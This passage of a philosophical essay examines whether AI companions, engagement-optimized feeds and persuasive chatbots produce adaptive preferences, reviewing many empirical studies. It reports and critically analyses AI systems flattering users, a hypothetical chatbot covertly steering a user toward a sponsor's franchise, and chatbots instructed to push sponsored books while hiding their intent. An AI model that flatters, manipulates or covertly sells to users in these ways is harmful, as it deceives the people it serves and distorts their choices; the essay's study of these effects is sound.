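If people go on wanting an AI companion after they have stopped enjoying it, the strength of their desire is poor evidence that the companion is good for them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people's wanting outlasts their enjoyment in this way. They found a direction in an open language model's internal activity that made its replies warmer and more personal when added, and colder and more formal when subtracted. They used it to make five versions of the model, ranging from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

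After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. At first they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones. To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked every week how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer models. People who had talked to warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to cold ones, but their emotional and social health was no better.

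So there is evidence that people can come to want a companion more while liking it less, but the changes were modest. Engagement with the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month. Individually, 23.0% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, but 45.2% came to both want it and like it more. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show the first pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

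The pattern is worrying, but it is not sour grapes, because the participants came to want more of something they had been given, while the fox wants less of something he cannot have. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI. A person with sour grapes would have begun to say that the conversations had never been much good. Wanting something more when about to lose it is closer to a counteradaptive preference, and wanting it without enjoying it is closer to addiction. Ruth could have this problem and sour grapes at once, since she might crave the companion and also have lost interest in friends.

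### Measuring what friendship is worth to someone

To find out whether Ruth has lost interest in friends because she could not get them, a researcher would have to measure how much she values friendship. Measuring her loneliness would not be enough, because people feel lonely when they have less company than they want, so someone who has stopped wanting company should feel less lonely. The French participants became lonelier, which suggests that they still wanted other people. If they had become less lonely, it would have been hard to say whether the AI had comforted them or they had resigned themselves to having less company. It was similarly hard to tell how ill the widows near Calcutta were from how little they complained. The relief that De Freitas and colleagues found is easier to interpret because it came within one conversation, which is too short a time for someone to resign herself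 to a life without friends.

None of the studies cited here measured how much companion users value human relationships in general. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for the French experiment, lists satisfaction with partners and friends, meals eaten alone and meetings with friends among the outcomes. It also includes a question about how much money people would want to give up generative AI for a week. A similar question about a week without friends would have provided evidence much closer to what is needed for the diagnosis.

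Guingrich and Graziano measured desire to connect by asking people how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". If the companion had produced sour grapes, this desire should have fallen. After one week, it was higher in the Replika group than in the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). It was still higher after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third. This counts against a rapid loss of interest in company. But the questions concern a passing need, which a chatbot might satisfy, and a person can care about her friends without wanting company at that moment.

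*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks, people who had discussed personal matters with a flattering AI were a little less satisfied with their real-world interactions than people who had used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The people who used the flattering AI did not spend less time with others. Someone can also be dissatisfied with their friends and still think that friends matter, and the dissatisfaction may be a sign that friends matter a great deal to them.

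The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). They asked 167 students, and then another 350, to imagine talking to various chatbots. Those who imagined an emotionally intelligent one reported less desire for offline relationships. But they were guessing how they would feel about a companion they had never had, so the results may not apply to Ruth, who has lived with hers for a year.

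A better study would recruit isolated people, ask what they would give up to have a friend, and give some of them an AI companion. Months later, the researchers would ask again, then offer everyone human company and see who accepted. The experiment with students shows that this offer could be simple, since texting with a stranger was enough to reduce loneliness. If companion users turned the offer down but later came to want it, we would have some reason to think that their earlier preference had been adaptive.

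### Exploitation and relief

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit lonely people. They draw on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it. A lonely user wants to stop being lonely, but the company earns more the longer she stays, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Muldoon and Parke point to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma, and to apps that charge extra for romantic or sexual content once a user has become attached. When Replika's maker briefly removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users were so distressed that online forum moderators posted suicide prevention advice.

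They argue that governments have cut back mental health services and places where people can meet, and that companion apps have filled the gap. They therefore do not blame the companies for causing all this loneliness. They add that users may stop practising the skills friendship requires, so that a temporary substitute makes friendship harder, though they accept that this does not happen to everyone.

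An incentive to keep people lonely does not prove that an app does so. Opticians profit from poor eyesight, but we would accuse them of exploitation only if their glasses made people's eyesight worse or they charged desperate people too much. Kirk and colleagues provide the strongest support for Muldoon and Parke on this point. They found that a moderately warm model was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, although warm models did not improve people's health. A company could arrive at that model by tuning its product for appeal, without intending to make users dependent.

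The case for companions is strongest for people like Ruth, who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Sen granted that a deprived person's satisfaction has some value, and the same is true of an evening's relief from loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the experiment with students, thinks companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Because people in distress are the most likely to seek support, it is unclear how much of these users' unhappiness the companions caused.

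Ruth may be both helped and exploited. A man who sells a stranded hiker water for all the hiker's money has saved the hiker's life and taken advantage of him. If we banned the companion and left the steps in place, Ruth would lose her relief and still have no friends.

### How Ruth's case scores

If Ruth's is a case of sour grapes, it has most of the five marks. Her options are restricted, and she devalues what is out of reach. She did not notice the change, so it was covert at least in the looser sense. Whether it was also covert in Colburn's stricter sense depends, as with the fox, on whether she has come to think badly of people or has simply stopped wanting friends.

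The other two marks require a comparison. Her life is probably worse than it would be with friends, but may well be better than it would be with neither friends nor an AI companion. Her conditions are unjust if the town could have included her but did not bother to. They would not be unjust if she had chosen to live alone on a remote island, though she might come to disparage company in the same way there.

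Elster, Khader and Cudd could all call this preference adaptive without changing their definitions, provided that living without friends is bad enough to conflict with basic flourishing and that the town's neglect amounts to oppression. The concept therefore applies where a companion fills a gap left by deprivation, but the AI is not what makes it apply. If Ruth had taken up crosswords instead, her loss of interest in friends would have been just as adaptive. The companion may have made friends easier to give up. It also created a new desire for the companion itself, which is a separate matter.

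This also divides the blame between the town, which put company out of Ruth's reach, and the provider, which makes money from her isolation. If the app is built to deepen her attachment, she has a complaint against the provider that ramps would not resolve. AI companions can themselves add to the shortage of company. Zhang and colleagues point out that when users spend time with them, the users' friends and relatives lose company too. For example, a neighbour who might have visited Ruth may be at home talking to his own AI companion.

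## Wants shaped by engagement-optimized feeds

Ruth was short of company before she installed anything, but Owen, the man with the evening feed, had plenty of other things to do and still does. If his wants have adapted to a shortage, the feed must have caused the shortage as well as the wants. Whether a feed can do that depends on how it works.

### How a feed can change a taste

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the software behind one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million users a day. For each user, the software keeps a long list of numbers that summarises what he has responded to in the past. When he opens the app, it narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It predicts how long he will watch each one and whether he will like or share it, then combines these predictions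 into a score, using weights that suit the company's business goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to his phone and updates its numbers as he watches some and swipes past others. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

Although no step in this procedure is designed to change anyone's tastes, what Owen watches today may affect what he wants tomorrow, and tomorrow's predictions will reflect the change.

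An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Owen's feed offers only short clips and essays. At first, he clicks on clips with probability 0.50 and on essays with probability 0.40. Each round, the feed shows the type he is more likely to click on, which raises his probability of clicking on that type by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. The feed therefore shows him only clips, and after 20 rounds the probabilities are 0.70 for clips and 0.20 for essays. If his probability for essays had started at 0.51 instead of 0.40, the feed would have shown him only essays, and he would have ended at 0.71 for essays and 0.30 for clips.

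Owen's growing taste for clips is cultivation, since it comes from getting clips rather than from lacking anything. His taste for essays falls because the feed no longer offers them. This is more like the fox's case, except that the fox wanted the grapes and failed to get them. Owen never looked for an essay in vain, so he has no frustration to relieve and no reason to call essays dull. He has lost interest through disuse, much as people lose a language they no longer speak. Elster explains adaptation by the need to escape frustration, so his account does not obviously cover this. Nor does Owen violate Elster's formal condition, because he favours clips over essays throughout.

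The feed in this example looks only one round ahead. Suppose essays grow on Owen faster, so that each one he sees raises his probability of clicking on the next essay by 0.03. The same feed would still show him clips, since he starts out more likely to click on a clip (0.50) than an essay (0.40), and it would get 11.9 clicks on average over the 20 rounds. A feed that planned for all 20 rounds would show essays from the start and get 13.7. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), points out that short-sighted systems can also cause unwanted shifts. In the example, only the planning feed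 turns Owen into a reader of essays, so deliberate influence need not be worse for him than accidental influence.

### Whether real feeds do this

The example assumes that people come to like what they see more of. Facebook (2021) published a model with a similar assumption, that people come to like a recommended item slightly more if it suits them and slightly less if it doesn't. But people also get bored, so we need evidence that real tastes change this way.

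Laboratory experiments show that a recommendation can change how much people say they like something. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings shifted towards those a recommender system had displayed. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports that cues from a recommender also changed how listeners rated songs, and that a "dislike" cue lowered ratings more when listeners trusted the system. When the system was right only 20% of the time, listeners tended to expect more from songs it marked as ones they would dislike, apparently because they had learned to take its cues as meaning the opposite. These experiments measure how a label affects ratings within a session, so they don't show how years of using a feed affect what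 people want.

The closest match to the toy example is *SimUSER* (2025), where a recommender showed only action and horror films. Ratings for those genres rose, and very different genres generally got lower ratings. But the 50 viewers were simulated by a language model, so the result shows that the pattern is plausible, not that people behave this way. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear evidence that real users of Goodreads, a book-rating site, became more predictable after it introduced recommendations in 2011. Recommendations are much less prominent there than in a video feed, so this is only mild evidence against an effect on Owen.

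In spring 2022, a video platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of its users, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and found that the campaign unexpectedly increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week it ran. Use stayed higher for weeks after it ended.

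Their explanation is that the software's estimates of some users' interest in celebrities were too low. It rarely showed these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. When they responded to the reminders, the software began to offer more videos of the same kind. On this account the users had the taste all along. Each user got at most one boosted video, generally under thirty seconds long, which is unlikely to have created a new taste. But the related videos that followed may well have strengthened the existing taste, and we cannot tell from viewing records how strong it was before. Viewing records can also lead us to underestimate a taste. Before the campaign, we would have inferred from them that these users did not care for celebrities, when they had simply seen very few celebrity videos.

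An experiment on the social network X gives better evidence that a feed can have lasting effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their political priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this asymmetry partly to people starting to follow conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed and continuing to follow them after it was turned off.

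On Elster's reversal test, a change that survives the return of the old conditions looks more like learning than adaptation. Here the old conditions did not fully return, because the algorithm had affected whom people followed, and a chronological feed shows posts from those accounts. To run the test properly, the researchers would also have had to restore the old list of accounts. They also measured opinions rather than wants, and they detected no effect on which party people supported.

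### What people say they want from a feed

If a feed had fully adapted its users' wants to itself, they would say they wanted what it gave them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked this on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological selection. The ranking also favoured tweets whose authors were angry, by 0.47 standard deviations.

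The engagement-based ranking served people a little better than a chronological feed did, except in politics, where it showed them tweets they said they did not want. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry, and it was also less partisan and hostile, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. The content people say they want is not always good for them or for public debate.

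Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed this on how their feeds ranked posts. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources and judged the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. This does not prove that they would enjoy regularly using such a feed themselves, since people may choose more high-minded news for others than for themselves.

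This gap is reassuring on the question of adaptation. A person who clicks on rubbish but wishes for something better is like the worker who keeps quiet about her wages but still wants more. She has adjusted her behaviour to what is on offer, but not her wants. Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no such gap, which made sense for their purposes, but someone looking for adaptive preferences would have wanted to interview them. Their feeds may have suited them, or they may have stopped wanting anything else. Owen, who says he has what he wants, would also have been excluded.

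In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which added news or promoted posts likely to reduce hostility between political camps. After up to six months, an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties had fallen by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences. If the old rankings had badly distorted people's wants, we might have expected use to fall sharply or well-being to improve. But the researchers could change the feeds only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the usual rankings on their phones.

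### Leaving when everyone else stays

A more drastic test is to take the platform away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, cite experiments that induced people to stop using social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This makes it doubtful that heavy use shows how much a platform benefits its users. Knowing whether these people also went back to interests they had dropped would tell us more about adaptation.

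Leaving a platform by yourself is also different from leaving it with everyone else. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have studied people who use a platform but would prefer that nobody did. Such a preference is coherent. Suppose a student called Mina would want $40 to give up a platform for a month while her friends stayed on it, because she would miss their plans and jokes. She might still pay $5 for everyone, herself included, to give it up. If the company looked only at the $40, it would conclude that she valued its product highly. But much of that sum would compensate her for being the only one absent, a loss she would not face if the platform did not exist.

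This trap restricts Mina's options because she cannot choose a month in which nobody uses the platform, which depends on other people. She can leave, but her friends would still be on it. The restriction is hidden from anyone who infers her wants from her use of the app, but not from Mina, who can describe what she is missing and put a price on it. Her preference is not adaptive so far, because she still ranks the unavailable option first. It would become adaptive if she gave up hope of that option and began to say that life before the platform had been boring.

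In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) use Sen's ideas to argue that endless scrolling is itself an "unfreedom". One of their reasons is that users cannot freely move to another platform, because a platform is more useful to each person the more people use it and because companies make it hard to communicate across platforms. This fits Mina well. Their other reason is that personalization keeps narrowing what a user sees to what he has already chosen. This is weaker support for the claim that Owen lacks options. Sen did not count opportunities that exist only on paper, but Owen can find an essay by typing a few words, so his situation is very different from living in a village without a school. The claim would be stronger if it no longer occurred to him to look for essays at all.

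### Justifying a feed by the wants it produces

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue against a defence open to companies, that they give people what they want. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences and finding good items for them, which assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. One difficulty is that predictions can make themselves true. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, call a predictive system "performative" when its predictions steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others.

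The toy example shows why this damages the defence. After 20 rounds, the operator can say that Owen should get clips because he clicks on them with probability 0.70 and on essays with probability 0.20. But the gap was 0.10 at the start and is now 0.50, so the feed produced four fifths of it. If the operator had shown him only essays for 20 rounds, the figures would have been 0.60 for essays and 0.30 for clips, and the operator could have defended essays in the same way. A standard that would justify whichever policy the operator happened to follow gives no reason to choose one over the other. Holton found that utilitarianism has this difficulty if wants adapt without limit.

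The operator might instead appeal to Owen's initial preferences, in which clips led by 0.10. That avoids the circularity, but such a small lead hardly justifies showing him only clips. This argument also assumes that other feeds hadn't shaped his earlier tastes.

A better reply is that teachers and parents shape preferences too, and we do not usually object. A music teacher whose pupils come to love Bach has changed what they want. She would defend her lessons by saying that the music is worth knowing, and not only that the pupils now enjoy it, since she could say that of almost anything she had taught them to enjoy. The operator of a feed can likewise claim that clips are worth watching, but it then has to argue that they are good for Owen, which click rates cannot show. How serious the problem is for actual platforms depends on how much they change people's tastes, and there is little evidence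 of large changes.

### Becoming a person who watches clips

Owen's habit may also change how he sees himself. Marin (2025), in *Becoming oneself online*, classifies such changes by how they come about. People may decide to change, as when someone starts an activist movement online, or an event may change them against their will, such as a wave of online hatred against them. They may deliberately take up a habit, perhaps with help from an online fitness group, or pick one up without choosing to. Marin thinks philosophers of technology have paid too little attention to slow, unchosen change because they usually look for someone who intended it. On a platform, many influences may combine without anyone intending the result.

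Marin also sorts environments by how they respond to a person. A loose environment offers no resistance to whatever he imagines himself to be, a rigid one resists any change, and a flexible one resists enough to make him adapt but leaves him more than one way to do so. Marin applies the scheme to three cases of habits that people did not choose. People who radicalise themselves by watching video after video are in a loose environment, because nobody contradicts them when they imagine that they are saving the world. Others check their feeds whenever they are bored, in an environment that Marin classes as flexible. In the third case, which Marin considers more serious than checking feeds, a person's identity becomes rigid. An influencer known for healthy eating may be unable to change her mind without losing her followers. An ordinary user gets more of what he clicked on last year, because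 the software relies on his staying predictable.

The scheme is useful because it is about whether people can still change, so it does not require a theory of which lives are good. Even if Owen's clips are excellent, Marin could still worry that Owen is now less likely to become someone who reads. The scheme is less useful for judging a platform as a whole, since the same platform can be loose, flexible or rigid depending on the user. Unreflective checking also belongs to the flexible kind of environment, which is supposed to be healthy, so whatever is wrong with it must lie in how the habit forms. Marin accepts that a monotonous feed does not force anyone to stay the same. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can help people be their authentic selves as well as hinder them. A teenager in a small town may learn from a feed that other people share an interest she thought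 was hers alone.

### Addiction as a rival diagnosis

Many people would simply say that Owen is addicted. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host takes it away. A well-meaning host who assumes that guests want what they eat will refill it.

They model this with a reflective self that decides whether to open the app and an impulsive self that can keep the session going. Let v be the value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of doing something else instead. After each item, the reflective self wants to go on with probability q, and the impulsive self is hooked with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. The expected benefit of a session is then (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), and its expected length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The user stays away if the expected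 benefit is negative.

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, Owen gets a benefit of 5 from the items he really wants. When p is 0.5, he watches 6 items on average and his net benefit is 4. If the company makes its videos more compulsive and p rises to 0.8, he watches 9 items and his net benefit falls to 1. At 0.9 his net benefit from opening the app would be -4, so he deletes it, but until then the company sees its product becoming more popular.

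Someone in this position could in principle train the feed by refusing to watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides whether to start on an item, while impulse determines how long she spends on it. If a tempting item holds her for ten minutes on average and a more rewarding one for five, she has to refuse the tempting one more than half the time before changing what the feed offers would increase engagement. Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will take on this burden, although an extra button for signalling disapproval would reduce it considerably.

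In both models, what the user really wants stays the same and the platform infers it wrongly. This is the main difference between addiction and adaptation, in which the wants themselves change. If Owen is addicted, he would welcome a lock that closed the app at ten o'clock. If his wants have adapted, he would see no point in a lock, and would need to spend time on other things before he could tell whether he missed them. Kleinberg and colleagues do not think that feeds are generally as bad as cigarettes, and they stress that some content is more like salad. The same person can also be both addicted and adapted. Compulsive watching takes up hours in which Owen might have read, and his interest in reading may fade as a result.

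### The feed on the five marks

Owen's case has fewer of the five marks than Ruth's. The feed restricts what it shows him, but he can easily find other things, so his options are only weakly restricted. Mina's are more restricted, because she cannot get her friends to leave with her. Neither devalues what is missing as the fox does, since Mina still wants it and Owen has merely lost interest.

The change in Owen's tastes was covert in the looser sense, since he did not notice it. It was probably not covert in Colburn's strict sense, since the young adults Kim and colleagues interviewed knew that the ranking favoured engagement over quality and still engaged with the low-quality posts.

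Whether the feed makes Owen's life worse depends on what it replaces. The experiments in which people left social media suggest he would lose little by stopping, and the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tried made no measurable difference to well-being. These results provide little evidence of harm to the average user, though they don't rule out serious harm to some. Unjust conditions are even harder to find. Owen was not deprived of anything when he began, and a company does him no injustice merely by offering him videos he likes. Mina has a better case that her conditions are unjust if the platform deliberately makes it hard to keep in touch with people who use a different one.

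None of this makes Owen's desire for his feed adaptive. His lost interest in essays is harder to classify, because it results from what the feed stopped offering him. If he came across an essay he would once have enjoyed and said that nobody sensible reads such things, he would sound much more like the fox, but we would still have to ask whether he had ever missed reading essays.

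## Wants changed by persuasive and flattering chatbots

Owen lost his taste for essays because his feed stopped showing them to him. A chatbot can change what someone wants without hiding anything, by giving him reasons to want something else or by pressuring him. Afterward he can usually do everything he could do before, and he may have heard of some new possibilities. Persuasion is therefore the hardest case for accounts on which a preference is adaptive only if the person's options are restricted.

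### Three conversations about a café

Leo is a nurse with some savings and a vague idea of opening a café. He discusses it with a chatbot in the evenings, and after a month he wants to quit his job.

The chatbot may have persuaded Leo by argument. It worked out how many coffees he would have to sell each day to pay the rent, and asked what he would live on if the first year went badly. If what it told him was true, he could give his sister the same reasons and she could check them.

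Or the chatbot may have flattered him. When Leo said he might be good at this, it replied that he had a rare gift for making people feel at home. It would have said much the same if he were bad with customers. Leo has learned nothing about cafés or himself, but he now feels sure of his plan.

The chatbot may also have manipulated Leo, even if everything it told him was true. Suppose a café chain pays the chatbot's provider for every new franchise owner. The chatbot brings up the café after night shifts, when Leo is exhausted, and whenever he mentions training to teach nursing, it lists the drawbacks and changes the subject.

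Whether the chatbot changed what Leo wanted by argument or by flattery, he can still stay in nursing or train to teach. Elster separates manipulation from adaptation, and he would call neither case adaptation, because Leo was not adjusting to the lack of anything.

### Opinions, choices and wants

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure political opinions rather than wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

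Among the 2,782 participants who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after one month. Two points is a large lasting effect for a single conversation of about 14 minutes, but we can infer little from it about what years of such conversations would do.

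Moral judgments are closer to wants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments was still present after two weeks. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance.

People may also act differently without wanting anything new. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, who seem to have acted on a want they already had. The experiments with debaters included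 a similar test with money, in which an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, against 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate, so there is no sign that the conversation left people with a lasting wish to help.

Leo's case is more like shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, then had 2,012 American readers of e-books each choose a book to receive. Of those who used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, so most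 of the difference came from the sales talk.

The researchers then offered each person a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between those whom a chatbot had persuaded and the rest. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but the sponsored books may also have been about as good as the ones people would otherwise have chosen. If a reader asks for a thriller and a chatbot persuades her to choose a different thriller, what she wants has hardly changed.

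It is easier to tell whether persuasion leaves people worse off when one option is better by any standard. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people such a choice, between two funds that track the same index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first fund takes $1 from every $100 a saver pays in and 5% of the final value, while the second takes $4 and 1%. Before any growth, the saver keeps 99 × 0.95 = $94.05 in the first and 96 × 0.99 = $95.04 in the second. Both amounts grow at the same rate, so the second fund is better whatever the market does. In the experiment, a chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by 29.3 points.

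These experiments show that chatbots can change opinions and choices, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that chatbots change what people want over months or years, apart from Kirk and colleagues' findings on attachment to warm chatbots.

### Flattery and advice

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the other group did. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants reported these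 judgments and intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know how many later apologised anyway.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring a want by asking people, over three weeks, how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of a sycophantic chatbot than for users of a neutral one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best.

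The best evidence against alarm comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including investing money and sharing it with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them could consult a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it drew the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push those choices apart.

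They argue that this happened because the chatbot also gave people useful information, which outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a right answer, people did slightly better after consulting it. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, but people still ended up no further apart than they were with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, so their results are compatible with this. A chatbot could tell Leo both that he has a rare gift and how many new cafés close, and he may pay more attention to the closures.

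Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophancy. But people may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that doesn't, and still tire of one that agrees with everything. They may also want more sympathy about a failing marriage than about an investment. Leo's plan is partly an investment and partly a hope about what sort of person he could be, so it is hard to say which finding applies to him.

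### The argument from hidden causes

Someone who wants to count Leo's desire as adaptive could ignore the lack of restricted options and argue as follows:

1. Adaptive preferences are suspect because their causes are hidden from the people who have them.
2. Some wants that AI systems produce by persuasion also have hidden causes.
3. Therefore, these wants are suspect in the same way.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) come close to this argument in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, where they apply Colburn's account of covert influence to AI. They conclude that manipulating people's preferences is unacceptable, but that learning and character planning are not objectionable.

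The premise about what makes adaptive preferences suspect is Colburn's, and people who hold other views can reject it. Khader's objection about flourishing and Cudd's about oppression would still apply even if the woman without schooling found out exactly why she had stopped wanting an education.

Whether persuasion has hidden causes depends on how strictly we define "hidden". Only 22.3% of the readers who talked to the promoting chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6% did when Salvi and colleagues told it to conceal its intentions. So the influence was usually covert in the looser sense that people did not report noticing it. Influence is covert in Colburn's strict sense only if it could not survive discovery, and the evidence mostly suggests that this influence could. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled these as sponsored,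 55.5% still chose one, which is not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels. Greubel and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was no less effective when investors knew that a bank provided it and had a financial interest in their choice. Concealment made the book-selling chatbot less persuasive, because it toned down its sales talk to avoid notice, and only 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book.

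But a label may not reveal enough. The chatbots often added warnings to their descriptions of books that were not sponsored, and of all their tactics, this was the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A reader who sees the label knows somebody wants to sell her one book, but may still take the doubts about another for honest advice. When the researchers explained the whole experiment and let people choose again between the book and the dollar, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those the chatbot had actively tried to persuade. The people who gave up the book may have wanted it only while they didn't know how they had been persuaded, or they may have resented being tricked.

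Flattery fits Colburn's definition better. If Leo is confident because he believes the chatbot's praise is a judgement of his abilities, he cannot stay confident on that basis once he learns that it praises everyone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who lost motivation and doubted their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and treated it as a form of therapy, so discovering the flattery does not affect everyone this way.

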